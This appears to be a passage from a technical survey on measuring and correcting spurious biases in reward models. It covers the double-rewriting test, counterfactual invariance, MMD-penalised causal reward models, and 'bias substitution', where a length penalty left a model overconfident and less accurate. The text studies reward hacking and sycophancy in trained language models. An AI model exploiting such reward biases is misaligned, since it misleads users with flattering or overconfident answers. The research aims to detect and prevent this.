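A developer can't turn a medical answer into a program and keep its content, so the test can't change the category itself. The developer has to guess which property of medical answers lowers their scores. That property might be caveats, such as a note that a symptom has other possible causes, if 80 percent of the medical answers contain one and only 20 percent of the coding answers do.

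One test is to have a language model delete the caveat and then compare the scores, but the model also fixes typos and smooths the style, and the reward model may respond to those changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cancels these side effects by rewriting twice. Suppose a medical answer scores 0.4, a rewrite without the caveat scores 1.5, and a second rewrite that puts the caveat back scores 0.7. The first rewrite scores 1.1 points higher than the original, but 0.3 of that comes from the changes to typos and style. Both rewrites include those changes, so comparing them with each other shows that the caveat itself lowers the score by 0.8.

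Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of y with the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one without it. For texts that start with the attribute, its estimated effect is the average of

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

For texts that start without it, the estimate is the average of r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). The overall effect is the average of the two estimates, weighted by how common each kind of text is. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting change the score by the same amount on average in both versions. If the second rewrite added another 0.1 points through polish, the estimated penalty for the caveat would shrink from 0.8 to 0.7.

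This test measures how the reward model responds to caveats, not whether it should respond that way. Doctors therefore have to judge the same rewritten pairs, much as people judged padded answers in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. If the doctors find the versions with and without caveats equally good, the 0.8-point penalty for caveats is bias. Caveats are 60 percentage points more common in medical answers, so the penalty accounts for 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 points of the gap, almost the whole excess of 0.5. The developer can then add 0.8 to answers with caveats in both categories. This is better than raising every medical score, which would also raise the scores of medical answers without caveats, which the reward model didn't under-score.

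Length is much harder to change in this way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, point out that it is difficult to make a counterpart of length 50 for an answer of length 100. If the longer answer lists four side effects of a drug, the shorter one may keep only two. A second rewrite can restore the original length by repeating those two or inventing two more. Neither version isolates length, because rewriting twice removes only changes that both versions share, and here the facts change along with the word count. Padding, detail and examples may have separate effects, with no single effect of length to estimate.

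### The right condition depends on how the data arose

Without good rewrites, a developer can still look for patterns that an unbiased model would have to show in ordinary data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, derive such patterns. Let X be a text, Y its label and Z an attribute that shouldn't affect a model's prediction f. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

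f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

We can't test invariance directly, because nobody observes both versions of a text. But invariance implies a statistical independence that we can test with ordinary data. The specific independence depends on how the text, label and attribute came to be related.

| How the data arose | Example | What invariance implies | Matching fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
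| The label shapes the text | A critic's star rating shapes the review, and Z is the film's genre | f ⊥ Z given Y | Equalized odds |
| The text shapes the label, and a common cause links Z to the label | Book reviewers are upbeat and book buyers vote generously, so upbeat reviews get more helpful votes | f ⊥ Z | Demographic parity |
| The text shapes the label, and the choice of data links Z to the label | A site deletes gloomy reviews unless readers find them helpful | f ⊥ Z given Y | Equalized odds |

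The last case also requires the link to be purely spurious, meaning that once Z is known, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect is enough to predict the label.

In reward modeling, annotators read an answer before they label it, so the text shapes the label. If medical questions lead to both more caveats and stricter annotators, the topic is a common cause, and an invariant score would be independent of caveats overall. If the developer collected medical answers mainly from conversations where users complained, the data are subject to selection, and an invariant score should be independent of caveats only among answers with the same label. These two conditions are generally incompatible, so the developer has to know how the data were collected to choose between them.

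Veitch and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong condition. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then swapped positive and negative adjectives to see whether the predictions changed. When the task was to recognise the product category, which shapes the text, the penalty for the wrong condition made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps. On a set of sentence pairs where "not" often signals a contradiction, the right penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of pairs the classifier handled worst, and the wrong one didn't help.

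Passing the test doesn't prove invariance. Suppose adding a caveat raises the score from 0 to 1 for half the answers and lowers it from 1 to 0 for the rest. The share of answers that score 1 is one half both with and without caveats, so the scores look independent of caveats even though adding one changes every answer's score.

A more serious problem is that reward parity assumes the part of the text that Z doesn't affect is statistically unrelated to Z. Hard medical questions may lead to both more caveats and worse answers. Answers with caveats should then score lower on average, and penalizing the difference would remove signal. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases.

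Invariance can also be the wrong goal. Enthusiastic reviewers may write in more detail, which makes their reviews more helpful. A model invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail too, even if that detail is useful everywhere.

### Causal reward models

Wang and colleagues apply this theory to reward models. Their penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between two distributions' averages over a family of smooth functions. With a suitable family, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, so it picks up differences in spread as well as level. For length, they sort answers into M bins and minimise

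Bradley–Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since each added bin has to be compared with all the others, 10 bins make 45 pairs and 60 bins make 1,770.

This marginal, or "unconditional", penalty pushes the bins toward demographic parity. The conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred answers and rejected answers only with rejected ones. Suppose a reward model gives every preferred answer 2 and every rejected answer 0, and annotators preferred 60 percent of the long answers and 40 percent of the short ones. The average scores are then 1.2 for long answers and 0.8 for short ones. The marginal penalty would push these averages together, while the conditional penalty would be zero. Leaving the difference alone is correct if annotators preferred the long answers because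 they were better, but it leaves the annotators' bias in place if they simply liked length.

The marginal penalty also pools answers to different prompts, so training can easily reduce it. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 words to one prompt score 0 and 1, and answers of 200 and 300 words to another score −1 and 0. The average score is 0 at every length, yet the longer answer scores 1 point higher on both prompts. MMD would still detect the wider spread at 200 words, but lowering both of the second prompt's scores equally has removed the difference in averages without changing the Bradley–Terry loss.

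In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took 1,727 examples and put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80 percent of them and the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained language models with each reward model and drew 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase on 93 percent of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63 percent with the marginal version and 20 percent with the conditional one. The researchers call this a test of sycophancy. The user in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so the results show that the models used the phrase less, but not whether they became more willing to correct a mistaken user.

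Another experiment used film, restaurant and shoe reviews. In each training set, every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food, so a model could learn to treat a mention of it as praise. The table averages the results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that don't mention the concept, and bias is the size of the false link between concept and opinion, where 0 is ideal.

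| Reviews | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: bias | Marginal: accuracy | Marginal: bias | Conditional: accuracy | Conditional: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.0% | 13.9 | 97.2% | 3.8 | 98.1% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 74.4% | 18.2 | 87.9% | 11.7 | 60.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 59.5% | 9.9 | 58.3% | 2.3 | 84.2% | 1.8 |

The conditional version had the least bias on all three, but on IMDB it was much less accurate than the ordinary model. A reviewer's opinion shapes the review, so a conditional penalty is the better choice here in theory. However, Wang and colleagues condition on whether the model's answer was the preferred one, not on the reviewer's opinion, so their penalty doesn't quite match the theory. They leave the reasons for the tradeoff to later work. For now, a developer has to try both versions and check accuracy as well as bias.

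Other causal methods act on the network or the training data. Shinoda and colleagues interpret their neuron intervention as estimating a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of an answer on its score when an intermediate quantity is held fixed. Here that quantity is the activity of the neurons linked to length or formatting. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add pairs of answers to the training data. Some pairs differ in one quality that should matter, such as factuality, while others differ mainly in surface features and are labelled as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the link between the score and what the prompt asks for, and reports a gain of 3.6 percent in RewardBench accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter model.

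### Where the bias goes after a correction

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a reward model can do well on its training data and fail elsewhere because it has learned the wrong causes of quality. Training a language model on the scores makes such failures more likely, because the language model produces answers unlike those in the test set. Benchmark accuracy may not reveal the problem. In experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 96.6 percent on RewardBench, and a corrected 2-billion-parameter model scored 89.1 percent. Yet a Llama 3 model trained on the smaller model's choices did slightly better on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench than one trained on the larger model's choices.

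*Reward Bias Substitution* analyses what can happen when a developer corrects one bias and then trains on the result. It starts from a list of measurable features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to average true quality among test answers to the same prompt that match on all the other listed features. Otherwise it is structurally relevant. For example, length is spurious if longer answers are no better once correctness, detail and confidence are equal. The classification therefore depends on the test answers and on which other features are listed. If detail is not on the list, length will usually count as relevant.

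In the simplest correction, the developer fits the scores on the test data as a weighted sum of the features, then subtracts the unwanted feature's contribution. If length has a weight of 0.3, the new score is r − 0.3 · length. Refitting on the same data then gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the correction always appears to work there.

The paper classifies the real outcome by comparing language models trained before and after the correction.

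| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome of a correction may also depend on which test data the developer used to fit it, for example because human and AI judges produced different labels.

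### Why test data can't separate these outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no measure computed from a fixed test set can reliably tell success from substitution or overcorrection, even when the true quality of every test answer is known.

The proof uses a reward model that adds length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters. In the test data, the three are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality.

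Suppose the language model's answers before training are also normally distributed, but with correlations between the three features. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, rewarding a feature with weight 1 shifts its average by 1/β and shifts the average of every other feature by its correlation with the rewarded one, divided by β. Removing the reward for length removes those shifts, so quality rises if longer answers tended to be worse and falls if they tended to be better.

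The table shows four starting models with β = 1. One correlation has the opposite sign from the one in the published proof, so longer answers are less confident, as they would be if they contained more caveats.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
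| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test data are the same in all four rows, so any benchmark score computed from them is also the same. Adding more test questions about sycophancy or style wouldn't help, because the rows differ in their starting model.

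The proof holds only if the test answers don't come from that starting model. If they do, and β is known, a developer can weight each test answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what training will produce. The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the test set will contain few of them.

A second theorem shows that measuring the trained models' true quality and spurious features is enough to identify the outcome. This nearly restates the definitions, and the difficult part in practice is measuring true quality.

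### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

The researchers then looked for substitution in ordinary training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
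| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, didn't change. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

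*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies this as harmful substitution, because confidence rose and accuracy fell. A length penalty discourages caveats because they add words, and reward models already tend to give higher scores to confident answers. But confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Some of the lost accuracy may be overcorrection, if the model needed the extra words to reach the right answer. The experiment can't separate these effects, though either would be a reason not to use the penalty.

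Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, although favouring short answers could have increased it as well. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

They also retested the length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on five reward models. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, it left the four newer models preferring shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for longer or shorter answers. One model's best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems fell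 by 3.6 points. Best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so they needed to check the correlation within prompts rather than the pooled one.

### What published methods report, and the remedy

The researchers surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own retests, including a retest of their earlier method, mechanistic reward shaping. Twelve others report that the trained language model improved, but not how its other spurious features changed. The remaining thirteen don't measure the trained model's true quality. None of the 30 has enough evidence to establish successful mitigation, and none measures the trained model's confidence. The methods may still have worked. Several of the length corrections discussed earlier produced better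 answers, which rules out overcorrection in those tests but not contaminated success.

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a corrected reward model with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two different language models. The developer should report changes in true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction, because a change of scale affects training without changing any rankings. Even then, the results cover only the features the developer measured.

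If true quality falls after the full correction, the developer should try subtracting only part of the bias. If some partial correction gives better results than no correction, the full correction was too large. If no partial correction helps, the attribute probably carried real information about quality.

For the gap between coding and medical answers, the developer could train small language models on answers selected with a bonus of 0, 0.4 or 0.8 for caveats. Doctors would grade the medical answers from 0 to 4, automatic tests would check the programs, and the developer would count caveats and record stated confidence in both. Suppose the doctors' average grade is 2.7 without the bonus, 2.9 with a bonus of 0.4 and 2.6 with 0.8, because the model trained with the 0.8 bonus adds warnings even when the question is simple. The developer should then use the smaller bonus, although the rewriting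 test estimated the bias at 0.8. If neither bonus raised the grades, the developer should ask the doctors whether some caveats in the rewritten pairs made the answers worse.
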